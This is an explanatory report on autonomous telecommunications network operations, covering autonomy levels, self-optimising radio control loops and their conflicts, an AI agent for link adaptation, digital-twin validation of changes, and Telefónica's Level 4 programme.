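# Autonomous network operations and digital twins: from decision support to self-operating telecommunications networks

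## How telecommunications networks are run and what the levels of autonomy mean

In autonomous network operation, software detects problems in a telecommunications network, chooses remedies and applies them, while people set the aims and handle exceptions. Operators, the companies that run telephone, mobile and broadband networks, have automated parts of this work for decades. For most of that time, the software raised alarms, drew graphs and carried out steps that engineers had written in advance. Operators now want it to make decisions as well. They measure their progress on a scale from Level 0, where people do everything, to Level 5, where the system does everything. Most are at Level 2 or 3 and are aiming for Level 4, according to *Network Automation and Autonomy Phase III* (2026), a report by the NGMN Alliance, an association of mobile operators.

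Operators want to automate their networks largely because of the networks' scale. A large operator manages equipment from several manufacturers across millions of cells and service settings, and according to Telecoms Tech News' *Level 4 autonomous networks explained* (2026), there are more alarms than control room staff can meaningfully read.

### From a phone to the internet and back

Suppose a passenger on a train starts a video on a phone. To get a radio link, the phone looks for a suitable signal from nearby base stations. A base station usually serves several cells, each of which is the area that one set of its radio equipment covers. Its software divides the available radio capacity among the phones in each cell many times a second. As the train moves, the network hands the phone over from one cell to the next. Base stations and their control software form the radio access network (RAN).

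The transport network uses fibre, microwave links and routers to carry the traffic of thousands of cells from base stations towards the operator's data centres. In many networks, a central controller keeps a map of all these links and calculates the paths that traffic takes.

The traffic then reaches the core, where the operator identifies the customer. *LLM-Powered Agentic AI for 5G/6G Networks* (Ameur, Mekrache and colleagues, 2026) describes the main functions of a 5G core. One handles access and tracks the phone as it moves, another manages the session, and a third processes the packets travelling to and from the internet. These functions are largely programs on servers, and they exchange messages over a standard web protocol, so a mobile operator now runs cloud infrastructure as well as masts and cables.

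A voice call on a modern network is a data session that takes the same route, with one more system to locate the other party and make their phone ring. In fixed broadband, a fibre or copper line to the house replaces the radio link, and the rest looks much the same.

The radio, transport and core parts of a network tend to have separate suppliers, management software and teams. A fault in one part can cause problems that show up in another, so the team that notices a problem often can't fix it. For example, a stuttering video may come from a crowded cell, a failing optical link or a wrong setting in the core.

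### The operations centre and the control loop

Engineers monitor all this from a network operations centre. AT&T opened an early one in New York in 1962, where staff could see switching and traffic on the long-distance telephone network in near real time. Today these centres handle nearly everything that does not require a visit to the equipment. TM Forum's *Level 4 industry blueprint* (2024), a guide from the industry association behind the autonomy scale, lists analysis, prediction, devising solutions, making decisions, dispatching technicians and operating equipment remotely.

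On a typical shift, the equipment sends in telemetry, which consists of measurements, alarms and logs. One cut fibre can set off hundreds of alarms, so a person or a program has to group them and find the common cause. An engineer then plans which settings to change, in what order and at what hour, and how to restore the earlier configuration if the change goes wrong, which is called a rollback. A colleague or a review board has to approve risky changes. The engineer makes the change and watches the measurements to see whether the fault has gone and whether anything else has broken.

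This sequence of observing, analysing, deciding, acting and observing again is a control loop. 3GPP, the partnership that writes the standards for mobile networks, similarly describes it as monitoring, analytics, decision and execution. Its standard on autonomy, published by the European standards institute ETSI as *5G; Management and orchestration; Levels of autonomous network* (2024), divides the tasks into five groups. Awareness means collecting and cleaning the data. Analysis means finding out what is wrong, or soon will be, and making recommendations. Decision means evaluating the possible operations and choosing one, and execution means carrying it out. Intent handling means turning a goal into working rules for the other tasks and checking whether the network has met it.

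ETSI counts a recommendation as analysis rather than decision, so a program can recommend the right remedy every time and still have no part in the decision.

### One overloaded cell, handled in different ways

When a match ends, the base station serving the cell beside the stadium may report that nearly all its radio capacity is in use. Download speeds are falling, while the next cell is half empty. An obvious remedy is to change the handover setting so that phones near the border switch to the next cell sooner. But those phones may get a weaker signal, and the neighbouring cell may fill up too. The settings for load balancing, handover and cell selection also affect one another, which is why ETSI treats this kind of tuning as a hard problem.

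With decision support, the software flags the overload, names a probable cause and suggests a new value. An engineer decides whether to accept the suggestion and, if so, enters the change in the management system. People in the field also call this open-loop operation, because nothing passes from the software to the network except through a person. However, *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses "open-loop" for steps that run as programmed with no correction from their results, which a script can do with nobody present.

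Under human-approved execution, the software prepares the exact change and applies it only after an engineer approves it. The engineer keeps the commit authority, the power to make a proposed change take effect on the live network. This arrangement is usually called a human in the loop. How much protection it gives depends on what the engineer can see before approving a change and how many requests arrive in an hour.

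In a closed loop, the software adjusts a setting without anyone approving each change. It measures the load, picks a new value, applies it and measures again, and it may restore the old value if speeds get worse. Engineers set a policy envelope in advance that limits how far the setting may move, in which cells and how often. They step in only for exceptions, which the NGMN Alliance calls having a human on the loop.

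Zhang and colleagues place these arrangements on a scale of delegation, which runs from manual operation through approval of every action, routine action within guardrails and wider action under constraints to a self-governing network. They keep this scale separate from four others, which describe how a system forms decisions, how it adapts, what knowledge it has and how people communicate with it. The separation helps when comparing real systems. Google's B4, a controller that steers traffic between data centres, uses fairly conventional optimisation but acts on its own within a fixed scope. An assistant built on a language model may draw on far richer knowledge to draft a configuration change but have no authority to apply it.

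### From autonomic computing to a common scale

The goal of building systems that manage themselves is older than current AI tools. In 2001 IBM launched an initiative called autonomic computing, named after the part of the nervous system that regulates heartbeat and breathing without conscious effort. IBM's engineers worried that computer systems were becoming too complex for the available staff to manage. They proposed systems that would configure, repair, optimise and protect themselves using control loops, while administrators wrote the policies. They also defined five levels, from manual management to full self-management.

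Since the late 1980s, a standard protocol had let central software read the state of devices from different makers and, where the device permitted it, change their settings. NASA combined that protocol with if-then rules to detect some problems and adjust selected parameters. Programmable networks later gave software much finer control over routes and capacity. But Zhang and colleagues observe that many of the resulting control loops each covered only one part of the network and did not provide end-to-end control.

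The industry also lacked an agreed way to describe an operator's progress toward autonomy. TM Forum's *Autonomous Networks* (2019), a white paper with contributors from Huawei, China Mobile, Orange, BT, Ericsson and Telstra, defined six levels, much like the car industry's levels for self-driving. The table gives TM Forum's 2024 version. "Both" means that people and the system share the task.

| Level | Executes changes | Monitors the network | Analyses problems | Decides what to do | Handles intent (the goal) |
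|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: manual | People | People | People | People | People |
| 1: assisted | Both | Both | People | People | People |
| 2: partial autonomy | System | Both | Both | People | People |
| 3: conditional autonomy | System | System | Both | Both | People |
| 4: high autonomy | System | System | System | System | Both |
| 5: full autonomy | System | System | System | System | System |

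The stadium cell shows how the levels differ in practice. At Level 0, an engineer reads the load figures and edits the handover setting by hand. At Level 1, the engineer works out the new value, but the system applies it and gathers some of the data. At Level 2, the system recognises the overload and helps to trace its cause using criteria engineers specified, and a person chooses the remedy. At Level 3, the system can also choose the remedy for some kinds of overload, again using rules people wrote. At Level 4, an engineer states what service people around the stadium should get, and the system works out the rules, applies them and checks the result. Level 5 extends this to every task in every part of the network.

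The scale has changed slightly since it first appeared. In the 2019 version, people did all the monitoring at Level 1 and all the analysis at Level 2. In the current table, as in the ETSI standard, people and the system share these tasks. TM Forum also changed its description of Level 3 from "intent-based" closed-loop management to loops that run on programmable policies, so an old claim to Level 3 may not mean quite the same thing as a new one.

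### What changes between Level 3 and Level 4

Three entries in the table change. The system takes over analysis and decision completely, and intent, which only people handled before, becomes a shared task.

TM Forum's definitions allow closed loops below Level 4. Level 2 allows them for specific units under fixed rules, and Level 3 allows them within certain parts of the network. So software that changes live settings without human approval may be only a Level 2 system.

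The larger difference is who writes the rules. At Level 3, the system closes the loop using what ETSI calls "control information", such as rules or policies, which people have defined. At Level 4, the system generates this information itself from the stated intent and reports whether the network has fulfilled that intent. People still define how the system translates intents, but they no longer write the rule for the crowded cell. An engineer can, in principle, read a Level 3 system's rules to learn in advance how it will handle an overload, but at Level 4 the relevant rule may not exist until the system needs it.

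A Level 4 system should also have a wider scope, acting on predictions as well as on faults that have already happened, and working across the radio, transport and core networks. The NGMN Alliance finds that today's optimisation programs for the radio network often improve one measure in isolation. The Level 4 design adds a function above them to coordinate their work. For example, it would weigh relieving a crowded cell against saving electricity by switching equipment off.

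People still have a role at the higher levels of autonomy. TM Forum's Level 4 target for fault management has the system repair faults that it can reach remotely, but requires manual review for some of them. For faults that need a technician on site, the system supplies the diagnosis and recommends a repair. The target is to automate at least 90% of the types of case. ETSI also specifies that a decision that a person has reviewed takes precedence over a conflicting one generated by the system at every level, in principle even Level 5.

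Each autonomy level applies to one kind of work in one part of the network, such as fault management in the RAN. TM Forum calls this a scenario. Level 4 covers "select scenarios", and only Level 5 covers all of them. Australia's NBN Co, for instance, holds a Level 4 validation for maintaining its fixed wireless service when atmospheric conditions bend the radio signals, but this validation does not cover its fibre network. By the time of the Innovate Asia 2026 conference in Bangkok, 20 operators held a total of 53 Level 4 certifications, according to TelecomTV's *Asia leads the way towards the autonomous, AI-native telco* (2026). Operators can also combine scores for many domains and processes into one weighted average, as Telefónica does in the programme that Computer Weekly's *Telefónica accelerates its transformation to autonomous networks* (2026) describes, but such an average can hide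 large differences between scenarios.

A level records who performs each task, not how safe the system is. Zhang and colleagues regard the degree of automation as an unreliable guide to whether a system should be allowed to change a network. The table supports their view, since it has no column for how often the decisions are right or how much damage a wrong one could do.

### Intents, agents and digital twins

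An intent states the result someone wants from the network, such as "keep the delay on this service at 15 milliseconds", without the steps to reach it, such as "move these phones to the neighbouring cell". Ameur and colleagues divide intent-based networking into five stages: recording the request, translating it into settings for each part of the network, resolving conflicts with other intents, activating the settings and continuing to check that they work. Most of the difficulty is in translation and conflict resolution, because a request in everyday language may have several technical readings and two reasonable intents can compete for the same capacity.

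In this report, an AI agent is a program that uses a language model to make a plan, calls other software as tools and may change the network. It differs from older automation mainly in flexibility. A fixed workflow stops when a case falls outside its rules, whereas an agent can gather more evidence and try another approach. Operators do not expect agents to replace the existing controllers. The NGMN Alliance expects agents to reason about the slower, more complicated questions and to call on proven, narrower programs for fast radio control. In one of its examples, a supervising agent sends questions about a customer's fault to a radio agent and a core agent, and resolves the disagreement if they report different causes. The alliance states that the operator remains accountable for whatever its agents do.

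A network digital twin is a model of one particular network, kept current with that network's own data, on which engineers or software can try out a change. It should show how a particular cell will behave tonight, with its actual neighbours and settings, whereas a general simulator can show how cells of a certain type behave. Trying a change on the twin before making it on the live network is a rehearsal. An operator can turn the rehearsal into a validation gate by blocking any change that fails on the twin.

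How far operators can trust a rehearsal depends on the twin's fidelity, which is how closely it behaves like the live network for the question at hand. A twin that reproduces traffic routing exactly may not model radio interference at all, which would make it useless for the stadium cell. A twin generally combines a copy of the network's layout and configuration with a model of how the equipment responds, and either part can be out of date or wrong.

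### Why mistakes matter

The NGMN Alliance argues that general-purpose agent technology needs hardening before it is fit for mobile networks, because they must be more reliable and predictable than ordinary business computing. The way operators build and control their networks supports this argument.

A broken mast cuts off service in one neighbourhood, but a broken control system can cut it off across a country, because a few core functions admit every phone to the network and a few controllers send settings to thousands of devices. Operators install spare copies of the important systems. These protect well against hardware failure but much less against a bad instruction, since the same instruction usually goes to the spare as well. Automation increases both the benefits and the risks of central control, because a closed loop can correct or misconfigure a thousand cells before an engineer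 has read the first alarm.

Emergency calls use the same radio, transport and core equipment as all other traffic. When a phone has no service from its own operator, it can normally place an emergency call through any other compatible network in range. But if the operator's base stations keep transmitting after its core has failed, the phone may still treat its own network as available and not look for another. Card payments, alarm systems and other companies' services may also depend on the network, often without their customers knowing.

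Some failures also make repair harder, because engineers usually reach distant equipment over a network. If that network has failed, they lose access along with the customers. Telemetry stops arriving, so they cannot see what is wrong, and the rollback command cannot reach the device. Automated repair has the same problem, since a closed loop that has cut its own connection cannot measure the harm or undo it. Operators guard against this with a separate management network, known as out-of-band access. Even its power supply and the system that checks engineers' passwords must be separate from the main network, or someone has to drive to the site.

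## Self-optimising radio networks: control loops that act without asking

Mobile networks have changed some of their own radio settings without human approval for more than fifteen years. 3GPP (2008) set out the main ideas in Release 8, the set of standards that introduced 4G (LTE), and operators in Japan and the United States began using them within about two years. In what the industry calls a self-organising network, base stations configure themselves when they join, adjust their settings as traffic changes and partly compensate for a neighbouring station that has failed.

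Much of the motivation for self-optimising networks was cost. On 2G and 3G networks, engineers set handover parameters by hand. According to 3GPP's *Self-configuring and self-optimizing network (SON) use cases and solutions* (2011), many operators found it too expensive to revise those parameters after initial deployment, even where they were poorly suited to local traffic.

### What the loops adjust

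A base station needs a list of neighbouring cells before it can hand a phone over to one of them. Automatic neighbour relations build this list from phones' reports. When a phone picks up a strong cell that is not on the list, the base station asks the phone to read that cell's full identity from its broadcasts, then adds the cell and opens a connection to it. Engineers can mark entries that the software must not remove or must not use for handovers. A related function chooses the short code by which phones recognise each cell. Only 504 codes exist, so distant cells have to share them, and the software must ensure that no cell has the same code as a neighbour or has two neighbours with the same code.

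Handover tuning deals with connections that drop as people move. If the network hands a phone over too late, as often happens on fast trains, the phone loses the old cell before it has joined the new one. If the handover comes too early, the phone joins a cell that covers only a small patch of street, soon loses it and returns to the old one. A phone may also go to the wrong cell, or bounce between two cells, which engineers call ping-pong. The loop adjusts how much stronger the new cell's signal must be, and for how long, before a handover starts.

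These failures can be hard to tell apart. Suppose a phone moves too early from cell A to cell B, loses its connection to B and reconnects to A. A then sends B a report of the lost connection, but the same report would result if the phone should have moved from B to A sooner. B would then correct a setting that was not at fault. 3GPP therefore has B keep a record, for a set number of seconds, of phones that have just arrived from A. If the phone is on that record, B reports to A that the handover was too early.

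Load balancing uses much the same controls to relieve a crowded cell, as in the stadium example. Base stations first exchange load figures. The survey *Mobility Management in Emerging Ultra-Dense Cellular Networks* (2020) describes LTE networks in which busy cells push phones onto another manufacturer's cells without checking the load there. The receiving cell may then refuse them service or send them straight back.

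### How engineers kept the loops safe

Under the 2011 design, engineers set a valid range for each handover parameter, and the base station picks a value within it using the manufacturer's own algorithm. This is an early form of policy envelope. For one offset, which governs how idle phones choose a cell, a draft note in the same document proposes a range of −10 to +10 decibels (dB), in steps of 0.2 dB.

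3GPP's *Self-Organizing Networks (SON) Policy Network Resource Model (NRM) Integration Reference Point (IRP)* (2018) also lets engineers set the target for each loop, the conditions that start it and the hours when it must not run. They can switch load balancing off entirely or forbid it from one particular cell to another. After each change, the software compares the result with the target and may roll the change back. Engineers can also run a loop in open-loop mode and require confirmation before it acts.

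These protections work well partly because the changes are small. A bad handover offset mostly affects phones near one cell border, the damage shows up in the measurements fairly quickly, and the software has a record of which value to restore.

### When two loops share one setting

The same protections work less well when several loops act at once. According to *From 4G to 5G* (2017), load balancing can work by changing the cell individual offset, a bonus that a cell adds to the measured signal of a particular neighbour when deciding whether to hand over. Handover tuning often changes the same offset. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mobility Robustness Optimization* (2025) describes the offset as the main setting that handover tuning controls, and notes that commercial networks run this tuning centrally, on measurements collected over a time window.

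Take the crowded stadium cell, A, and its half-empty neighbour, B. A phone moves from A to B when

signal of B + offset > signal of A + 3 dB

and returns when the signal of A is more than 3 dB above that of B. With an offset of zero, B must be 3 dB stronger before the phone moves, and A must be 3 dB stronger before it comes back. The 6 dB between these thresholds keeps small fluctuations in the signal from moving the phone back and forth. Raising the offset makes phones leave A sooner, but it also narrows the gap, to 6 dB minus the offset.

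Suppose load balancing aims to keep A below 85% of its capacity, and handover tuning aims to keep the share of handovers that phones reverse within seconds below 10%. Every 15 minutes, whichever loop has missed its target moves the offset by 2 dB. The figures in the table are invented for illustration.

| Time | Offset | Gap | Load on A | Load on B | Handovers soon reversed | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
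| 18:00 | 0 dB | 6 dB | 95% | 50% | 2% | Load balancing adds 2 dB |
| 18:15 | 2 dB | 4 dB | 87% | 58% | 4% | Load balancing adds 2 dB |
| 18:30 | 4 dB | 2 dB | 79% | 66% | 12% | Handover tuning subtracts 2 dB |
| 18:45 | 2 dB | 4 dB | 87% | 58% | 4% | Load balancing adds 2 dB |
| 19:00 | 4 dB | 2 dB | 79% | 66% | 12% | Handover tuning subtracts 2 dB |
| 19:15 | 2 dB | 4 dB | 87% | 58% | 4% | Load balancing adds 2 dB |

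This continues until the crowd goes home. Neither loop is faulty, and every value is well within any range an engineer is likely to have approved. Rollback does not help either, because each loop checks its change against its own target. Load balancing has met its target at 18:30, when the load on A is below 85%, and so has handover tuning at 18:45, when few phones are bouncing.

3GPP's 2011 design lets base stations avoid some of this by negotiating. If B made it harder for phones to return by the same amount that A made it easier for them to leave, the gap would stay at 6 dB and the ping-pong would stop. But with an offset of 4 dB, a phone would then stay on B until A was 7 dB stronger, which is about five times the power, and its connection might drop.

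### Priority, locking and joint optimisation

Under 3GPP's definition, functions conflict when several of them try to change the same or related settings and at least one may miss its target as a result. Its 2018 specification lists policies engineers can give the coordinating software, such as ranking the functions, temporarily forbidding further changes to a setting, preferring certain values, or weighting the targets.

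Either ranking stops the oscillation, but one of the targets is missed. If handover tuning ranks first, the coordinator rejects the load-balancing request at 18:45. The offset stays at 2 dB, A stays at 87%, and downloads at the stadium stay slow. If load balancing ranks first, the offset stays at 4 dB and 12% of handovers are wasted.

Locking the offset for an hour after each change gives the loops time to measure the effects properly and protects them from reacting to a brief burst of traffic. In this example, though, it only slows the cycle, from four offset changes an hour to one.

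In joint optimisation, one program chooses the offset by considering both targets. At 3 dB, the load on A would be 83% and perhaps 7% of handovers would bounce, which meets both targets. Neither loop would have found this value alone, because each changes the offset in steps of 2 dB. However, the joint program needs a model to predict the effects of untried offsets, and on a busier night there may be no offset that meets both targets. Engineers then have to decide how many wasted handovers they will accept to relieve the cell. *Modeling, implementation and performance analysis of mobility load balancing for LTE downlink* (2016) likewise describes the usual outcome as a compromise between the two functions.

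Real conflicts are often harder to detect than this one, because loops can conflict without changing the same setting. Tilting an antenna moves a cell's border, which changes the best handover offset for that cell and its neighbours. *6G* (Soldani, Nahi and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Japanese operator Rakuten Mobile, also warns that locks and fixed priorities have their own problems. A low-ranking function may never get its turn, as happens to load balancing under the first ranking above, and an urgent task may have to wait while a minor one holds the lock.

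### From built-in functions to rApps and xApps

Base station manufacturers traditionally supplied this automation with their own equipment. Verizon, the American operator, describes a move towards open platforms, called RAN intelligent controllers, that can run independent developers' programs. Programs called rApps run on the slower version of the controller, handle control loops that take a second or longer, and can use data from a wide area. Those called xApps run closer to the base stations and handle loops of roughly ten milliseconds to a second.

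In November 2026, Verizon and Ericsson announced plans to install Ericsson's controller across Verizon's national network. Telecompaper's *Verizon commences roll-out of AI RAN optimisations through Ericsson Intelligent Controller* reported that the first installations were expected before the end of the year. The companies' announcement, in Investing News Network's *Verizon and Ericsson partner to transform AI-native Autonomous Networks*, describes programs already running on the live network. Ericsson's Cell Shaper adjusts the beams of advanced antennas around the clock in a fully autonomous closed loop. Verizon wrote its own rApp to move home broadband devices from 4G to 5G, so engineers no longer have to deal with failed handovers by hand. Verizon still has to test other programs, including ones that detect anomalies and explain their causes.

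According to the announcement, the autonomous programs raised downlink throughput by up to 8.9% and uplink throughput by up to 8%. These are the best results, and the companies do not report the average, the number of cells or the baseline. The figures are good evidence that the loop runs on a live network and can help, but weak evidence of how much a typical customer will gain.

Cell shaping is also an old idea, and 3GPP's 2018 specification warns that a base station that reshapes its cell without constraint may make handovers to its neighbours less reliable. It therefore proposes that engineers prepare a limited set of coverage patterns for the base station to switch among. The Verizon announcement does not describe the limits on Cell Shaper. Those limits will matter more as operators add programs, because cell shaping, traffic steering and handover programs all affect the same cell borders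 and may come from different companies. Ericsson's platform has more than 100 rApps available. AT&T is also installing the platform, with programs from Aira Technologies and others, according to TelecomTV's *Verizon adds AI smarts with Qualcomm’s RIC*.

Rakuten Mobile gives a fuller account of the limits on its live energy-saving loop. Every 15 minutes, the system collects measurements, forecasts traffic and decides what to do with each cell. It can only reduce a 4G cell from four transmitting antennas to two, or switch a 5G cell off or on. If service gets worse, the software reverses the change and waits before trying again. After repeated failures, it stops acting on that equipment and opens a ticket for an engineer. A 5G cell sends no performance data while it is off, so the loop monitors the 4G cell beneath it to judge the effect of the shutdown.

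In February 2026, TM Forum gave this loop a score of 4.0 for the kinds of energy saving within its scope. Soldani and colleagues note that TM Forum checks the assessment method and the supporting evidence, not the network's actual performance, and that the energy saving of about 20% is the operator's own estimate.

### An agent that adjusts the radio link

The Verizon and Rakuten loops work over minutes or longer. In *Leveraging AI Agents for Autonomous Networks*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) built an agent for a decision that base stations make many times a second: how densely to pack data into a radio transmission. This setting, called the modulation and coding scheme, has 28 options in their system. A higher option carries more data but leaves less protection against noise, so more blocks arrive damaged and the base station has to resend them.

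Base stations already make this choice automatically. The usual method estimates signal quality from the phone's reports, picks a suitable option from a table and then corrects the estimate based on how many blocks arrive intact. Wu and colleagues point out that the correction can take dozens of transmissions, by which time the signal may have changed again.

Their agent has three paths, which run at different speeds:

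- A set of fixed rules bypasses the neural networks and reacts at once. One such rule forces a safer option when the block error rate rises above 0.1%.
- An xApp makes the ordinary choices. One neural network uses the past 100 transmission intervals to predict errors over the next five. The program also retrieves the five most similar situations from its memory. A second neural network then picks the option with the best expected reward, but it may go no more than two steps above the option that past experience recommends.
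- A language model in the cloud handles intent. An engineer types an instruction such as "Prioritize reliability for URLLC" (ultra-reliable, low-latency communication), and the model converts it into three weights, for errors, throughput and delay. These weights change what the xApp counts as a good result.

The language model therefore never chooses a radio setting. This keeps a slow and sometimes unreliable component out of the fast loop, but the model can still do harm through the weights. The permitted ranges allow a weight of 1 for throughput and 0 for errors, which would be a terrible choice for a remote-controlled machine. The fixed rules would then be the main protection.

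Wu and colleagues tested the agent in a laboratory with two commercial phones, two radio units and one baseband unit, the computer that runs the base station. They kept the signal strong and almost constant, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 27 dB, give or take 1 dB. They repeated each five-minute test five times. The table gives the average results, including those for versions of the agent with one part removed.

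| Version | Throughput in the broadband test | Block error rate in the reliability test |
|---|---|---|
| Usual method | 308.4 Mbps | 0.059% |
| Full agent | 320.7 Mbps | 0.009% |
| Agent without prediction | 305.0 Mbps | 0.081% |
| Agent without memory | 311.5 Mbps | 0.012% |

The full agent raised throughput by 4% and cut block errors by about 85%. Without prediction, it did worse than the usual method on both measures. This makes sense because the xApp needs 1.2 to 2.8 milliseconds to reach a decision, while a 5G base station in this frequency band typically schedules transmissions every half millisecond. The decision arrives several slots late, so it has to suit conditions in the near future.

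The gains look real for these conditions. A strong, steady signal leaves little room to improve on the usual method, as Wu and colleagues say, so a 4% gain is respectable. But the test left out the conditions in which link adaptation is difficult, such as people walking behind buildings or travelling by train, or crowds of phones competing for capacity. The usual method also already met the paper's reliability target for this type of service on average, at 0.059% against a limit of 0.1%, although it had spikes above the limit that the agent largely suppressed.

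Wu and colleagues claim that the design meets TM Forum's criteria for Level 4, at which the system derives its own rules from an engineer's stated goal. They count the language model's weights as self-configuration, the xApp's choices as self-optimisation and the prediction of bad signals as self-healing. The experiment supports only part of this. The usual method also runs without human approval, so a gain over it is evidence of better control, not greater autonomy. Translating the engineer's goal into rules would distinguish Level 4, but the paper reports no test of how often the language model chooses suitable weights or what happens when it doesn't. Self-healing would also require repairing faults, not just predicting weak signals. The agent resembles a Level 4 system for one narrow task, but unlike Rakuten's energy loop it has had no outside assessment. TelecomTV's *The week in AI-native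 telco (31 Oct-6 Nov 2026)* (2026) reports that Batelco, an operator in Bahrain, will run a commercial trial of Ericsson's version of AI link adaptation.

### Why a millisecond loop cannot rehearse each action

To rehearse a change, the twin must receive the current state of the network, apply the change, calculate the effects and compare them with the limits. An operator can wait minutes or even hours for the result before changing an antenna's tilt. But a rehearsed choice of modulation and coding would be out of date, because the signal would have changed before the result arrived.

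A faster computer would solve only part of the problem. The twin would also need data on the state of the radio channel to each phone at the moment of each decision. The base station measures this imperfectly and with a delay, and sending the measurements to a twin elsewhere would add more delay. The number of decisions is also a problem. A cell that makes one every half millisecond makes 2,000 a second, and 100,000 such cells make 200 million a second.

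Slower decisions are numerous too. Soldani and colleagues assume, for illustration, that a dense national network with 100,000 to a million cells needs about a million configuration decisions a day, or roughly twelve a second. It would be hard to test all of these beforehand in a full twin too, especially if each run has to cover an evening's traffic.

### Matching the check to the action

Soldani and colleagues therefore propose different checks for different actions. A full digital twin would test high-impact changes, and a quicker predictive model would screen routine ones. Real-time loops would run without individual checks, within policy envelopes that engineers had validated beforehand.

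Under the proposal, an action is too risky for quick screening and goes to the twin if its effects cross from one administrative domain into another, if no automatic action can reverse it, or if the screening model has not been trained on similar cases. It also goes to the twin if a performance measure is already so close to its limit that the model's normal error could hide a breach. The system works out which equipment an action could affect by following configuration dependencies outward from the target.

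The screening model must predict a range for each measure, not a single value. A change can go ahead only if the whole range stays within the limits throughout the forecast period. Suppose that no more than 1% of calls may drop. If the model predicts a drop rate between 0.5% and 0.9% after the change, the change can go ahead. If it predicts between 0.7% and 1.2%, the range crosses the limit and the system escalates the decision to a slower check.

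The range should contain the true result 99% of the time, and calibrating it requires at least 99 comparable past cases for each type of action. An agent does not pick its actions at random and may tend to pick changes whose harm the model underestimates, so average accuracy is not enough. The proposal therefore requires 99% accuracy among the actions that agents actually select, which is much harder to establish. It also includes a running check over the latest 10,000 screened actions. About 100 results should fall outside their predicted ranges, and more than 200 would raise an alarm.

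How much work this saves depends on how many actions the quick model can handle. If a fraction q must skip it, and it escalates a fraction p′ of the rest, the total needing a slower check is

p = q + p′(1 − q).

For example, if q is 20% and p′ is 10%, p is 28%, so 280,000 of a million daily decisions would still need the twin or a person. Nobody has measured either fraction. Soldani and colleagues also exclude antenna tilt and handover hysteresis (the margin that prevents ping-pong) from quick screening until someone measures how far ahead the model can reliably predict their effects. These are among the oldest automatic adjustments in mobile networks, and they would face one of the stricter checks.

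If a check fails or is unavailable, the system blocks the action, except for a small set of emergency measures that the twin has tested in advance, such as isolating a program or cancelling its credentials. Without this exception, an attacker could prevent the operator from containing the attack by disabling the validation system.

Rakuten has shown a working energy loop and has used AI agents in support work on its live network, but it has not evaluated the tiered checks, which remain a design. The paper also marks the defences against outdated data, conflicting agents and malicious instructions as "not evaluated". A later section describes a working system in which a digital twin gates every action on an optical network, where changes are slower and the physics is easier to model.

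### How to validate an envelope

An envelope moves the rehearsal earlier. Engineers must ask whether every action the envelope permits will be safe in every situation where the loop may take it, rather than whether one action is safe now. Simple limits on each setting do not answer this much larger question. The draft range of −10 to +10 dB in steps of 0.2 dB contains 101 values, so a cell with a separate offset for each of six neighbours has 101⁶ combinations, or about a trillion, without counting variations in traffic.

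Engineers can shrink the problem by limiting the choices, as 3GPP does with prepared coverage patterns and Rakuten does with a handful of energy-saving actions. If a cell and its six neighbours each have four approved patterns, there are 16,384 combinations. A twin could plausibly test them all at several traffic levels.

It also helps to limit the relationship between settings. In the stadium example, an offset of 6 dB would be well within the draft range but would leave no gap between the two handover thresholds. Requiring a gap of at least 3 dB would have prevented most of the ping-pong, whatever the loops requested. Limits may also have to vary with the service. Wu and colleagues give a target error rate of 10% for ordinary broadband and 0.1% for ultra-reliable services, so a limit strict enough for ultra-reliable services would needlessly slow broadband.

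For a fast loop, engineers can test the controller instead of each action. They run the actual program against a simulated network for many hours, with missing measurements, sudden crowds and other loops changing the same cells. The results apply only to conditions like those tested. For instance, the link-adaptation experiment supports letting that agent operate with a strong, steady signal, but provides little evidence about what limits it would need on a moving train.

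No accepted method yet turns such tests into a guarantee about service on a large network, and Soldani and colleagues list this problem among their open research questions. Statistical guarantees usually assume that future cases will resemble past ones. A closed loop weakens this assumption because its actions change the network it measures next. New buildings, software updates and additional rApps also change the network. An envelope therefore needs an expiry condition as well as limits. It also needs a tested way to restore the earlier configuration, since switching off the controller stops further changes but does not undo those already made.

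## Telefónica's programme: from recommendations to Level 4 operation

Rakuten's energy loop earned a Level 4 score for one kind of task, whereas Telefónica, a Spanish telecommunications group, wants to average Level 4 across nearly all the work on its networks in Spain, Germany and Brazil. Its programme, the Autonomous Network Journey, started in 2021 and covers work from network design to repair. Andrea Folgueiras, the group's technology chief, contrasts this with operators that focus only on fault management, according to TelecomTV's *Telefónica is all in on autonomous networking* (2026).

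Telefónica is replacing older equipment with more open, software-based networks, building a shared platform for data and automation, redesigning its procedures and retraining its staff. According to Operator Watch's *Why Telefónica’s Journey to Autonomous Network Level 4 Depends on Operations* (2026), Nilmar Seccomandi David, who directs the programme, argues that automating an old procedure unchanged wastes some of the benefit. In TM Forum's *How Telefónica plans to achieve Level 4 AN by 2030*, Seccomandi calls changing the organisation's mindset the biggest challenge.

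Some of the resulting software is still decision support. O2 Germany's Network Operations Agent, built with generative AI, suggests diagnostic steps and possible solutions based on earlier cases, according to RCR Wireless News' *O2 Telefónica develops AI assistant for network operations* (2026). O2 hopes to process more incidents automatically, but under its 2030 goal people would still handle complex or unusual ones.

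### How Telefónica calculates its score

Telefónica starts from TM Forum's scale and adapts the method to its own networks. It divides each country's network into six domains: fixed access, mobile access, transport, IP (the routers that direct internet traffic), core, and telco cloud (the servers that run the core's software). It scores each domain on planning, testing, deployment and operations, which gives 24 categories per country and 72 in all, many of them subdivided. Transport, for instance, includes optical and microwave links, and operations includes fault and performance management.

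The scores for individual activities feed into scores for processes, domains and countries, and finally into one score for the group. STL Partners' *Telefónica* describes quarterly audits of progress. In *Telefónica accelerates its transformation to Autonomous Networks*, the company describes each country's result as a weighted indicator but does not give the weights.

By this method, the group scored about 1.1 when the programme began, 3.05 in mid-2025 and 3.42 at the end of 2025. The board now tracks this score alongside revenue and customer satisfaction. Progress is uneven. Operator Watch reports that IP is the most autonomous domain in all three countries and cloud the least, and that testing lags behind the other processes even within IP.

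Telefónica's targets are an average level of 3.75 by 2028 and 4 by 2030 across three of the group's four main markets. It announced them in November 2025 with its 2026–30 plan, Transform & Grow, which kept the programme's original aim of Level 4 by 2030. In March 2026, its chief technology officer stressed that the company had made this commitment in front of shareholders and analysts, according to RCR Wireless News' *Telefónica targets AI-era monetization with automation push, transport overhaul* (2026). Both targets were still in place in September 2026.

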